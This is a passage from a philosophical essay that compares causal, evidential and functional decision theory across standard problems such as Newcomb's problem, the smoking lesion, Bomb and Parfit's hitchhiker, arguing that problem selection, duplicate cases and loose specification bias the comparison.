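| Transparent Newcomb | Acting after seeing the prediction | Two boxes: $11,000 | Two boxes: $11,000 | One box: $990,010 |
| Bomb | Keeping to a policy after seeing its cost | Right: −$100 | Right: −$100 | Left: almost $0 on average, but death in the case described |
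| Death in Damascus | A choice that undermines itself | Stay 50.05% of the time: −$499.50 | Stay: $0 | Stay: $0 |
| Psychopath button (illustrative units) | An act that is evidence of its own danger | Press about 6.6% of the time: −5.6 | Refrain: 0 | Refrain, if psychopathy depends on the procedure: 0 |

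## How the choice of problems changes the ranking

CDT can look slightly better than EDT or far worse, depending on which of the nine standard problems are included. The table adds up average winnings over some small sets of these problems. In the last three rows, the figures for Bomb cover only the person who sees the bomb, with death valued at −$1,000,000.

| Set of problems | CDT | EDT | FDT | Ranking |
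|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, twin Prisoner's Dilemma | $12,000 | $1,990,000 | $1,990,000 | EDT and FDT level, then CDT |
| Smoking lesion, XOR blackmail | $491,000 | $489,010 | $491,000 | CDT and FDT level, then EDT |
| Newcomb, smoking lesion, hitchhiker | $522,000 | $1,500,000 | $2,480,010 | FDT, EDT, CDT |
| Smoking lesion, hitchhiker | $511,000 | $510,000 | $1,490,010 | FDT, CDT, EDT |
| Bomb | −$100 | −$100 | −$1,000,000 | CDT and EDT level, then FDT |
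| Newcomb, Bomb | $10,900 | $989,900 | −$10,000 | EDT, CDT, FDT |
| Smoking lesion, Bomb | $500,900 | $499,900 | −$499,000 | CDT, EDT, FDT |

None of these sets looks odd. The three problems in the third row come from the abstract of the FDT paper, where Yudkowsky and Soares point out that FDT beats CDT on Newcomb's problem, EDT on the smoking lesion, and both on Parfit's hitchhiker. All three are famous, and other people invented them.

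Still, the choice of problems affects FDT's rank less than its rivals' ranks. FDT has the highest average winnings, alone or tied, in all nine problems, so no selection from them can put it behind another theory. Three theories can finish in 13 different orders, counting ties, but selections from the nine problems can produce only five. Four are the orders in the first four rows, and the fifth comes from the hitchhiker alone, which puts FDT first and CDT and EDT level behind it. The selection therefore determines only whether FDT shares first place and which of CDT and EDT does better. FDT can lose first place only under a different score or with a problem from outside the nine, such as a diagonal problem, which is built from a theory's own output so that doing the opposite wins more.

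If Bomb is scored by the outcome for the person who sees the bomb, each of the three theories comes first alone on some pair of problems. EDT wins on Newcomb's problem and Bomb, CDT wins on the smoking lesion and Bomb, and FDT wins on Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion, with $1,491,000 to EDT's $1,490,000. But the totals that include Bomb combine an average over everyone who enters one problem with the outcome for a single unlucky person in the other. A critic who scores Bomb this way should score the hitchhiker problem the same way. FDT would then come last there too, since someone already in the city is $1,000 better off refusing to pay.

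Winning on the standard problems is also less impressive than it sounds. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine "alphabetical decision theory", which picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet, to answer the complaint that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. They say it does poorly in most dilemmas, but that depends on which dilemmas one counts, and it does very well on the standard ones. When the acts are named "one box" and "two boxes", "cooperate" and "defect", "pay" and "refuse", and "Left" and "Right", it one-boxes, cooperates with its twin, pays the driver, and takes Left. Over the eight problems with dollar payoffs, its followers win an average total of $4,457,020, compared with $4,460,020 for FDT, $2,499,910 for EDT, and about $523,400 for CDT. This is partly an accident of English, because an alphabetical agent who thinks of two-boxing as "both boxes" will two-box. But the accident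 helps this much only because most of the large prizes in the standard problems go to agents who will give up $1,000.

### Problems built as counterexamples

Many of the standard problems entered the literature as objections. Andy Egan published the psychopath button in his 2007 paper "Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory". Soares and Fallenstein devised XOR blackmail, which they called "Evidential Blackmail", as an objection to EDT. MacAskill devised Bomb as an objection to FDT in "A Critique of Functional Decision Theory".

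XOR blackmail replaced the smoking lesion, an older objection to EDT that had become less effective. Defenders of EDT could reply that the agent's craving already gives her the evidence that smoking would. Philosophers call this reply Ellery Eells's "tickle defence", and Soares and Fallenstein set out to find a case where it fails. Soares and Levinstein say in a footnote that they prefer XOR blackmail for this reason, and because the smoking lesion requires an agent who is unsure of her own desires. These are good reasons for choosing a problem if the aim is to refute EDT, but they don't show that the problem is typical of the choices an EDT agent will face.

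There is no obvious limit to the number of such problems. A footnote in *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the FDT paper, mentions some variants of Death in Damascus that were cut for being "needlessly cruel to CDT". The remark is a joke, but it fairly describes how the published set came about. Including those variants would have added to CDT's losses without making it a worse theory.

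Some theories also receive more critical attention than others. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, says that apparent counterexamples to CDT have "proliferated", and lists cases by Egan, Arif Ahmed, Jack Spencer and Ian Wells. Soares and Fallenstein describe CDT as the standard theory among academics, which makes it an obvious target. FDT has had far fewer academic critics, and MacAskill wrote his critique of it partly because academic decision theorists had said so little about it in public. The number of published counterexamples to a theory therefore largely reflects how many people have tried to find them.

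### Theories tuned to known problems

Philosophers respond to counterexamples by changing their theories, and then the old problems stop being a fair test. Kment gives a clear example, which starts from a bet that Ahmed invented. An agent can raise her arm or keep it down. Let P be the claim that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws of nature, guaranteed that her arm would stay down. Raising it wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if P is false. Keeping it down wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if P is false.

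The agent is certain that the past and the laws determine everything, so P is true exactly when she keeps her arm down. Keeping it down therefore wins her $1, and raising it loses her $1. But P is about the past, and a CDT agent holds its probability constant. Calling that probability c, she calculates

raise: 10c − (1 − c) = 11c − 1

keep down: c − 10(1 − c) = 11c − 10

She raises her arm, which looks $9 better whatever c is, and loses $1.

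Kment wants a theory that gets this bet right and also respects the case for CDT in Newcomb's problem. Kment proposes that the agent use EDT on the assumption that facts outside her influence determine her act, and CDT on the opposite assumption. She then averages the two results, weighting each by her confidence in its assumption. In the bet she is certain that such facts determine her act, so she uses EDT and keeps her arm down.

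The theory may well be right, but its success with the bet and with Newcomb's problem is weak evidence for it, because Kment designed it around those two problems. The examples by Egan, Spencer and Wells would be a better test. Kment thinks they raise separate difficulties and leaves them for future work.

*Egan and Agents* repairs EDT more directly. The agent first tests whether EDT would mislead her, which the paper holds it would in Newcomb cases. If it would, she replaces her real conditional probabilities with fictive ones that she sets equal to each other. In Newcomb's problem, both of EDT's sums then use the same probability of a full box, so two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead, as it does under CDT. The repaired theory deserves no credit for passing Newcomb cases, since the repair is a special instruction for them.

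Statisticians call the general problem overfitting. A curve with enough adjustable parts will pass through every point in a set of data, including the mistaken ones, but predict new points badly. The essay *Biting Bullets* discusses Timothy Williamson's suggestion that philosophical theories can go wrong in the same way. It mentions two precautions statisticians take, keeping some data back for testing and penalising complicated models.

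FDT does well on simplicity because it applies one rule everywhere, and Yudkowsky and Soares stress that it needs no ad hoc adjustment for each new problem. But the rule relies on a graph of what depends on the agent's procedure, and the analyst can adjust that graph. The verdict in the psychopath button problem, for example, varies with whether psychopathy depends on that procedure. Soares and Levinstein argue that FDT also gets Murder Lesion, an alleged counterexample, right once the case is specified correctly. They may be right, but an analyst who already knows which answer would count against FDT might have drawn a different graph if the other answer had been the damaging one.

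FDT has less support from problems that were introduced after it was proposed. Soares and Levinstein say the flaws of EDT and CDT lead them to FDT, and the problems in the FDT paper's abstract were all well known when it was published. Of the nine problems, only Bomb appeared after that paper, two years later. FDT passes Bomb if the standard is average winnings, but fails for anyone who shares MacAskill's judgement about the person facing the bomb.

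### Duplicate problems

A set can also count the same problem twice. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, calls the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem "one and the same problem" and shows it by removing details from Newcomb's problem one at a time. The agent gets a million if and only if a predictor forecasts that he will leave his thousand. The forecast doesn't have to come before his choice, as long as he has no effect on it. Nobody has to make a forecast at all, as long as the million depends on a process that could be used to make one. Running a replica of the agent would be such a process, and another person in the same position is a kind of replica, though perhaps a poor one. The condition then becomes "I get my million if and only if you leave your thousand", which is the Prisoner's Dilemma.

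CDT, EDT and FDT each treat the twin problem as they treat Newcomb's problem, so the two effectively count as one. Across all nine problems, EDT finishes first or joint first in four (Newcomb's problem, the twin, Death in Damascus and the psychopath button) and CDT in two (the smoking lesion and XOR blackmail). Merging the twin into Newcomb's problem cuts EDT's lead to three to two. If *Smokers and psychos* is right that Egan's cases "add nothing new" to the existing case against CDT, the button doesn't count separately either, and the two theories tie at two each.

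Renaming the parts of Newcomb's problem turns it into the smoking lesion, with smoking in place of taking the $1,000 and avoiding cancer in place of getting the million. Gibbard and Harper's argument that nobody could consistently one-box and smoke works for this reason. The names make no difference to EDT or CDT. EDT uses only the payoffs and the probability of getting the million given each act, while CDT uses only the payoffs and the unconditional probability of getting the million. With the same numbers in both problems, each theory must recommend either two-boxing and smoking or one-boxing and not smoking.

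Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion should count as separate problems. Followers of EDT finish far ahead of followers of CDT in Newcomb's problem because they get more favorable forecasts. They finish slightly behind in the smoking lesion because they give up smoking but have the lesion just as often. FDT also distinguishes the two problems, so merging them would remove a distinction it relies on. Keeping them separate concedes to FDT that the distinction might matter, but this seems a smaller fault, since a causal decision theorist can still argue that it doesn't. Two problems should therefore count as duplicates only if every theory in the comparison treats them alike and they reward its followers alike.

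### The case for a single counterexample

A biased choice of problems need not trouble a philosopher who isn't counting how many each theory gets right. A decision theory makes a claim about every possible choice, so one counterexample is enough to refute it. Similarly, a mathematician who finds a number that breaks a conjecture about all numbers doesn't have to show that the number is typical or that she found it by chance. On this view, a biased search for counterexamples is a good way to test a theory, because we have some reason to trust a theory that survives determined critics.

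*Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on a book by Ahmed, argues that a case can count against EDT without being realistic, so long as it is coherent and EDT gives clearly bad advice in it. Its example is a modified smoking lesion, in which a gene causes cancer and, separately, a desire to smoke so strong that carriers would rather smoke and have cancer than do neither. The agent lacks the gene but doesn't know this. All carriers smoke, so refraining would give her the excellent news that she lacks the gene, and EDT recommends it. The tickle defence doesn't help, because she cannot tell what her own desires are. The commentary expresses some doubt about whether the case is coherent, which the objection requires.

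Strange cases are also more informative, because CDT, EDT and FDT agree on most of a person's decisions, such as the student's choice about whether to study. A random sample of decisions would mostly produce ties. Soares and Fallenstein add a practical reason for using strange cases. They want a rule that would stay reliable in an AI system facing situations its programmers never imagined, so it has to get odd cases right as well.

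This is a strong argument, and it justifies much of what decision theorists do. Its weak point is the comparison with mathematics. The mathematician can prove that her number breaks the conjecture, but the decision theorist has to persuade people that the advice is bad. Kment presents Newcomb's problem as a counterexample to EDT, while Soares and Fallenstein count problems of the same kind against CDT. The problem offers only two acts and each theory recommends a different one, so it can refute at most one of the theories, and professional philosophers are far from agreeing on which.

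A theory's defender can reject even a widely shared verdict. Moti Mizrahi argues that a counterexample shows only that either the theory or some auxiliary assumption is false, such as the assumption that intuitions about imaginary cases are a good guide to the truth. *What Good are Counterexamples?* (Weatherson 2003) gives a reason for sometimes blaming the intuition. Most philosophers abandoned the theory that knowledge is justified true belief because of cases where someone is justified and right but only by luck. Weatherson suggests that they may have given up "a simple, systematic and largely successful theory" too easily. A defender of FDT can say the same about Bomb, and a defender of CDT about the psychopath button. Because defenders of any of the theories can give this reply, it does little to help us choose between them.

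Isaacs and Levinstein know that intuitions differ and that any sensible theory is the best by its own measure, so they look for a case that makes EDT's measure seem foolish. In their story, John pays to make a red light less alarming. EDT's defenders like to ask two-boxers why they aren't rich, but the people who pay in John's position are tortured just as often as those who don't, and are a dollar or two poorer. Isaacs and Levinstein compare them to someone who pays for false warnings of migraines so that each real warning will be less upsetting. To fix the weakness caused by John's memory loss, they also make one light bright and the other dim so that he never has the same experience twice. Paying then lowers his confidence that he will be tortured from 90% to about 86.7%, whichever of the main views about such uncertainty he holds. This is about as good as a single counterexample gets,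 because it uses a favourite argument for EDT as an argument against it.

Even a perfect counterexample to EDT would not show that CDT or FDT is better. All three theories face serious candidate counterexamples, and if one is enough to refute a theory, all three are probably false. To find the least bad theory, we have to ask how often each goes wrong and how badly. On severity, MacAskill claims that FDT's advice in Bomb is much more implausible than the worst advice of EDT or CDT. But this compares only the worst known cases, and critics have had less time to look for cases where FDT does badly.

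### What a selection rule would have to do

A comparison that ranks theories therefore needs a rule for choosing problems, and that rule has to be fixed before anyone works out which theory wins. The rule should cover payoffs as well as scenarios, since the size of the prizes can decide whether an EDT agent cooperates with an imperfect twin. The nine standard problems can no longer be chosen this way, because their results are already well known. A partial substitute is to test each theory on problems that appeared after it. For FDT, that means Bomb and newer cases such as John's, where Isaacs and Levinstein accept FDT's verdict that John shouldn't pay.

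The set of problems should cover every feature on which the theories differ, and include some ordinary choices on which they agree. The ordinary choices won't distinguish CDT, EDT and FDT, but they will expose a rule that succeeds by luck. For example, an agent that picks the alphabetically first option will choose "not study" over "study", for an expected value of −0.6 instead of 0.1. Duplicate problems should count as one.

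Each problem also needs a close variant in which the same habit no longer helps. The smoking lesion is such a variant of Newcomb's problem, because giving up the $1,000 is worthwhile in Newcomb's problem but wasteful in the lesion case. A variant of the twin Prisoner's Dilemma could have two prisoners whose choices match only because they share a gene. Including a case against each of two rival theories is not enough to balance the set. Soares and Fallenstein pair XOR blackmail, their case against EDT, with a case of real blackmail against CDT, using the same sums of money. An EDT agent pays in both, a CDT agent pays in one, and neither case is aimed at a theory like FDT.

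A mirror image doesn't always reverse the result. Suppose that Death, still a perfect predictor, always goes to the city where the man will not be. Staying in Damascus is then safe and free, and fleeing is safe but costs $1,000, so EDT and FDT agents stay. If a CDT agent's probability of staying is s, he calculates

stay: s × $1,000,000

flee: (1 − s) × $1,000,000 − $1,000

and flees whenever s is below 0.4995. Leaning towards fleeing makes him more confident that Death is in Damascus, which makes fleeing look better still. A CDT agent who starts out expecting to flee therefore pays $1,000 to escape a Death who would have left him alone if he had stayed.

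## Specifying a problem so that every theory faces the same one

A balanced set of problems is of little use if readers fill in the details of each problem differently. Most standard problems are one paragraph long, and that paragraph usually omits something needed to work out what at least one theory recommends.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. FDT recommends refusing, which Schwarz thinks is insane. Schwarz specifies that the blackmailer predicts extremely reliably but not infallibly. If the blackmailer were infallible, an FDT agent could reply that it would never be in this position. Schwarz also specifies that the victim is certain never to face anything similar again. If there might be more blackmailers, the benefit of deterring them could outweigh the harm of refusing, and a CDT agent might refuse too.

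MacAskill's Bomb needed a similar repair, because the story doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) points out that the predictor can't write a true note about its forecast until the simulation has finished. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) therefore changes the story so that the predictor works out what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left, and plants a bomb only if the answer is "take Right".

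Problem statements most often omit how the predictor works, what the agent knows and when, whether the agent's beliefs are true of agents like it, and whether it can bind itself or randomise. Even a formal statement can omit these facts. *A Simple Formal Language for Probabilistic Decision Problems* (2024) presents Newcomb's problem as a short program, with $1 in the open box and $10 or nothing in the other. The program picks a choice at random, keeps only the cases where the prediction matches the choice, and compares the outcomes, which are $1 for taking both boxes and $10 for taking one. This is all an EDT agent needs, but the program doesn't specify why the prediction matches the choice. A CDT agent also needs to know that the choice doesn't cause the prediction, and an FDT agent needs to know whether the prediction comes from a model of its procedure.

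Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, attribute the whole paradox to loose specification. The usual statement allows two ways to factor the joint probability of the choice and the prediction. One multiplies the probability of each choice by the probability of each prediction given that choice, which favours one-boxing. The other multiplies the probability of each prediction by the probability of each choice given that prediction, which favours two-boxing. Wolpert and Benford prove that the two models are incompatible, so a careful statement of the problem must pick one.

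Specifying a problem fully ensures that any disagreement between theories is about the same case, but it can't settle which theory is right. Yudkowsky and Soares give their EDT agent and their CDT agent the same table of probabilities for Newcomb's problem, and the two still choose differently.

### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

The smoking lesion depends on what the agent knows about herself. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a version with small numbers, in which a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Avoiding cancer is worth 10 and smoking is worth 1, so the four outcomes range from 1 for smoking without cancer to −10 for cancer without smoking. The agent thinks cancer 80% likely if she smokes and 20% likely if she doesn't. EDT then gives

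smoke: 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7

refrain: 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2

and she refrains, although smoking does her no harm.

Eells's tickle defence denies that a realistic agent would have these probabilities. The gene works through a desire that she can notice (the "tickle"), so feeling it already gives her the evidence that smoking would. Suppose the desire alone makes her 80% confident of cancer. That figure now applies to both acts:

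smoke: 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7

refrain: 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 0 = −8

If she feels no desire, the figure is 20% for both acts, and smoking is again ahead by 1. EDT therefore recommends smoking, as CDT does.

The defence fails if the agent can't detect the desire, or if the gene also influences her choice in some other way. Yudkowsky and Soares's formal version of the smoking lesion rules out detection. People with the lesion value smoking at $1,000, people without it value it at −$1, and none of them can tell which preference they have. Eells objected that agents who don't know their own desires are unrealistic, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree.

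The earlier results, in which CDT and FDT lead EDT by $1,000, assume that everyone enjoys smoking. If only the half of the population with the lesion enjoys it, only half of CDT and FDT agents smoke, and the average lead over EDT falls to $500.

Yudkowsky and Soares also find a deeper fault in the problem. In a population of EDT agents, nobody smokes, so smoking can't correlate with the lesion. The statistics that persuade the agent not to smoke therefore don't hold for people like her. They could be true only if she lived among people who choose differently, and she would also have to be unaware of the difference.

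Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the problem is "badly confused", say they include it only for its historical significance, and recommend that philosophers abandon it. Yet in their abstract they count it as a win for FDT over EDT. If the problem is as confused as they say, that win should not count. FDT still comes first on the other two problems in the abstract, Newcomb's problem and the hitchhiker, with $1,979,010, compared with $1,000,000 for EDT and $21,000 for CDT. But EDT doesn't do worse than CDT on either of them. The case against EDT then depends on problems such as XOR blackmail, where noticing one's own desires doesn't help.

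*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* also calls the smoking lesion unfair to EDT, but its reason is that the agent doesn't know about the lesion. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, she does. So even two defences of FDT that both call the problem unfair give the agent different beliefs.

Requiring true beliefs doesn't always settle what an agent will do. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent choosing between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and she then needs a $1,000 check-up. If she believes she almost always takes $1, then taking $100 is a sign of a cosmic ray and has an expected value of −$900, so EDT recommends taking $1. If she believes she almost always takes $100, then taking $1 is the sign of a cosmic ray, and EDT recommends taking $100. Following EDT makes either belief true, so the problem must also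 specify what she expects of herself at the start.

### How the predictor works

FDT recommends one-boxing if the predictor models the agent's procedure and two-boxing if it only checks for a gene. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that most ways of predicting people are more like checking for a gene. A predictor might know that Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box, or might rely on how the agent has behaved before. If so, FDT would recommend two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem, although the appeal of one-boxing was a main reason for proposing FDT.

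The nationality example is weaker than it looks, because EDT recommends two-boxing there too. An English agent who knows that the predictor leaves the box empty for all English people learns nothing about the box from her choice. This is the tickle defence again, with nationality in place of the desire to smoke. A hidden gene is a better example for MacAskill, because an EDT agent who can't tell whether she has it will one-box.

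CDT's verdict can also depend on how the prediction is made. A comment on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* points out that an agent who might be the predictor's simulation has a causal reason to one-box, because the simulation's choice determines whether the box gets filled. Let s be the agent's probability of being the simulation, and suppose even a simulated agent wants the real one to get the money. One-boxing then gains s × $1,000,000 and two-boxing gains (1 − s) × $1,000, so CDT recommends one-boxing whenever s is above about 0.1%. The usual claim that CDT recommends two-boxing assumes the agent is sure it is real.

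| How the predictor works | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models the agent's reasoning, and the agent is sure of being real | Two boxes | One box | One box |
| Runs a simulation that the agent can't tell from reality | One box | One box | One box |
| Checks for a gene that the agent can't detect | Two boxes | One box | Two boxes |
| Goes by a nationality that the agent knows | Two boxes | Two boxes | Two boxes |

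All four methods are compatible with a 99% success rate. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* suggests using randomised trials to find out whether a predictor tracks people's decisions or something that correlates with them. For example, researchers could persuade a random half of the players to one-box before the predictor examines anyone. A predictor that models reasoning should change its forecasts for that half, whereas one that checks genes would not.

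MacAskill also objects that FDT's verdict can change abruptly. In a series of processes that starts with a gene and gradually comes to resemble a predictor, FDT must switch from two-boxing to one-boxing at some point, although neighbouring processes barely differ. One reply in the comments is that a traveller also switches hotels abruptly when one price rises slightly above the other. But the two hotels are about equally good at that point, so the switch hardly matters. If a process either counts as running the agent's procedure or doesn't, the value of one-boxing could jump by hundreds of thousands of dollars from one process to the next.

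The reply is stronger if the prediction can depend on the agent's procedure by degrees. Demski, commenting on MacAskill's critique, imagines a Scot who two-boxes because of a fairy tale that 10% of Scots read as children. If her procedure had returned "one box", the other readers' procedures might have too, and that might or might not have changed the forecast for Scots. With the standard payoffs, a very weak dependence is enough, because FDT recommends one-boxing whenever that output raises the probability of a full box by more than 0.1 percentage points.

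### When two processes count as the same procedure

A predictor rarely runs an exact copy of the agent, so FDT needs a way to decide which processes count as running the agent's procedure. MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about this. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the first doesn't. The two compute different things if the foreign sign means "negative", but the same thing in different notation if it means "positive". Nothing about the machines determines which reading is right. If any reading is allowed, part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's procedure, and an FDT agent would have to imagine the economy changing with its choice.

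Schwarz raises a related objection. FDT requires an agent to consider what would follow if a mathematical function returned something it doesn't return, but in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood. It would follow that the box is empty, that it contains a million, and that it contains a round square. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog renewed the criticism in a 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum where many defenders of FDT write. According to *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reply to that post, Bentham's Bulldog argues that nobody could ever make such suppositions precise.

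Demski agrees that this is a serious problem but replies that other theories face it too. CDT also starts from a graph that somebody has to supply. An EDT agent that is itself a computer program may be able to prove what it will do, so it too must reason about acts it provably won't take. The theories are therefore more alike in principle, but in practice people agree far more often about what causes what than about which processes share a procedure.

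*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* tries to do without an absolute notion of sameness. Two processes match if relabelling the inputs and outputs of one turns it into the other, so the two calculators match. An agent first works out what CDT recommends. It then looks for processes that probably match its own decision-making, and calculates what it could gain by choosing as if it also set their outputs, allowing for the chance that they don't match. If nothing beats CDT's recommendation, it follows CDT. Nobody has found a match with the US economy that an agent could use, so the agent ignores the economy.

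This proposal gives clear answers for simulators and genes, but less clear ones for cases in between. Under it, an agent facing a shrewd human predictor should usually two-box. With the standard payoffs, that is right only if the human's forecast hardly depends on the agent's decision. According to the post, agents who differ in their ability to find matches will also rightly choose differently. A comparison that uses this version of FDT must therefore specify how good the agent is at finding matches.

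### The hitchhiker and the human driver

The predictor in Parfit's hitchhiker is a driver, which makes the problem look more realistic than Newcomb's. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, though, the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy, which few real drivers could do. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* replaces the driver with a near-perfect predictor. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* keeps an ordinary human and argues that people constantly reveal which rules they follow, sometimes by publishing long blog posts about them.

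The driver needn't be very good. If the driver judges correctly with probability q whatever the agent's policy, the two policies are worth

pay: q × $999,000

refuse: (1 − q) × $1,000,000

and paying is better whenever q is above about 0.5003. What matters more is where the driver's accuracy comes from. In the comments on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, one reader argues that FDT wouldn't pay a human driver, who merely reads facial expressions and doesn't run the agent's procedure. The same reader later allows that the agent's expectation of paying might itself result from the procedure's output. That seems the better view if the agent looks sincere because she has worked out that she will pay. It wouldn't apply to someone who simply has an honest face.

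A lie detector also responds only to what the agent believes. An agent who wrongly expected to pay would pass the test and then keep the $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares rule out this case by assuming that CDT and EDT agents can foresee what they will do in the city.

They also assume that the agent can't bind herself. If a CDT agent could bind herself to pay while still in the desert, she would, because doing so causes the driver to rescue her. She would then average $989,010, the same as an FDT agent. If binding costs c dollars, FDT's lead over CDT is exactly c, as long as c is below $979,010. Above that, a CDT agent would choose not to bind herself and risk being left in the desert. The hitchhiker problem therefore measures how much an agent saves by not needing to bind herself, which depends on a cost that the problem doesn't specify.

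It also matters when the agent learns of the problem. The hitchhiker hears the offer before the driver judges her, so she has a chance to bind herself. In the version of Newcomb's problem in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a demon scans the agent's brain the night before without her knowledge, so she learns of the problem too late to bind herself.

People disagree about whether someone can bind themselves just by resolving to do something. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* argues that they can, since deciding at night to get up early often works. A comment on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* replies that someone who resolves to wash the dishes tomorrow must still decide tomorrow whether to wash them. The post on commitment grants that how far such resolutions hold is an empirical question. Until it is settled, a comparison should treat all agents alike. If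 thinking about it in the desert can turn an FDT agent into someone who will pay, the same should be possible for a CDT agent.

Randomising raises similar difficulties. Suppose the driver rescues anyone who is more likely than not to pay. An agent who could bind herself to a random device would set it to pay 51% of the time and save $490 on average. The kind of device also matters. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish a truly random coin, which even Death can't predict, from a pseudorandom one, which is unpredictable only to the person using it.

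### A template

Demski suggests that every decision problem should be stated with a definite way of putting agents into it. For the hitchhiker problem, this means starting in the desert, because a story that starts in the city omits everyone the driver left behind. Starting in the desert gives readers the information they need to judge either the agent's policy there or her act in the city, though it doesn't settle which they should judge. The template below adds the other facts discussed above.

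| What to state | Parfit's hitchhiker |
|---|---|
| How agents enter | Every agent starts in the desert and meets the driver once |
| Options | In the city, pay $1,000 or refuse |
| Payoffs | Survival is worth $1,000,000 and death $0; gratitude, guilt and reputation count for nothing |
| What the agent knows, and when | In the desert, everything in this table, including what she will do in the city; in the city, also that she is safe |
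| How the predictor works | The driver reads whether the agent expects to pay, and rescues her if so |
| What depends on the agent's procedure | Her expectation, and through it the driver's judgement |
| Accuracy | 99% for the followers of each theory, taken separately |
| Binding | Impossible, including by resolving to pay |
| Randomising | The agent has no random device |

When the problem is stated this way, CDT and EDT agents refuse and average $10,000, while FDT agents pay and average $989,010. If the driver is right only 60% of the time, the averages become $400,000 and $599,400. If the driver is 99% accurate but agents can bind themselves to pay for free, all three average $989,010. If the driver goes only by how honest the agent's face looks, FDT agents refuse too, so the problem no longer separates the three theories.

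## Scoring by money won

Once a problem is fully specified, anyone can calculate how much money each theory's followers win. Many one-boxers think this settles Newcomb's problem, and they ask two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" With a 99% accurate predictor, EDT agents average $990,000 and CDT agents average $11,000.

### From riches to rationality

Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, call this the best-known argument for EDT. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out their version in four steps:

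1. On average, one-boxing returns more than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better.
4. So CDT commits its followers to the foreseeably worse option.

Ahmed and Price conclude that one-boxing is rational and CDT is wrong. The second step, that the gain is foreseeable, matters because ending up richer proves little by itself. A lottery winner ends up richer than someone who didn't play, but nobody could have foreseen the win.

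Two-boxers accept the figures but deny that they show one-boxing to be rational. In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), Wells considers two ways to argue from greater winnings to greater rationality. One is to add the premise that a choice is rational if and only if it has the highest expected return. But the expected return, calculated from the probability of each outcome given the act, is what EDT tells agents to maximise, so the premise assumes that EDT is right.

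Wells thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. EDT agents end up richer than CDT agents, and the best explanation is supposed to be that EDT gives rational advice and CDT doesn't. This version doesn't assume EDT from the start, but it fails if something else explains the difference in wealth better.

### The reply from unequal opportunities

Causalists have another explanation, which Gibbard and Harper gave in 1978 and Lewis and James Joyce later endorsed. They say one-boxers win more because they have better opportunities. A typical two-boxer took the larger sum available, $1,000 rather than nothing, while a typical one-boxer took $1,000,000 when $1,001,000 was available. Lewis writes that two-boxers "never were given any choice about whether to have a million". He calls one-boxers "pre-rewarded" because "rewarded" alone might suggest that their choice causes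 the payment.

Wells illustrates the reply with a game called Bluecomb. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but an observer fills the opaque one if the player has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, always takes one box and usually gets $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, always takes both and usually gets $1,000. Blue ends up far richer, but only because of the observer's policy, and he loses $1,000 every time he plays by leaving the other box.

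In a comparison of all one-boxers with all two-boxers, both groups face the same rules, the same $1,000 and the same predictor accuracy, but box B is full for 99% of one-boxers and 1% of two-boxers. Among players with a full box B, two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, and the same is true among players with an empty one.

Bluecomb shows that riches can reflect opportunities, but it differs from Newcomb's problem because Green knows his eye colour. Under EDT he should therefore two-box, just as he should when the predictor relies on nationality. Wells makes the cases more alike by supposing that the predictor scans players' brains for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have. The property then resembles blue eyes, but the predictor also resembles one that checks for a gene. The analogy is weaker for a predictor that models the player's reasoning.

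Lewis didn't think one-boxers had to accept the causalist reply. He called the dispute a standoff, because an EDT agent can never be in the position of a CDT agent who knows that the act her theory condemns is the one that pays. To prove it, he imagines a predictor who announces that he will leave the million only for people he expects to make whichever choice EDT condemns. EDT condemns one-boxing when

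P(million | one box) < P(million | two boxes) + 0.001

since $1,000 is a thousandth of $1,000,000. But if EDT condemns one-boxing, the predictor gives the million to one-boxers. The probability on the left is then close to 1 and the one on the right is close to 0, so the inequality is false. If EDT condemns two-boxing, two-boxers get the million, and EDT recommends two-boxing after all. If the two acts tie, EDT condemns neither and nobody gets the million, but then two-boxing is better by $1,000 and there is no tie. No such predictor is possible.

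One objection is that if an EDT agent is certain she will two-box, the probability of getting a million given one-boxing is undefined. Lewis answers that someone who is certain what she will do is no longer deliberating.

The proof explains why one-boxers find the taunt persuasive, but it gives EDT less of an advantage than it seems to. An EDT agent never expects to be poorer for following her theory, because following it means picking whichever act goes with the most expected money.

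### Whether agents make their own opportunities

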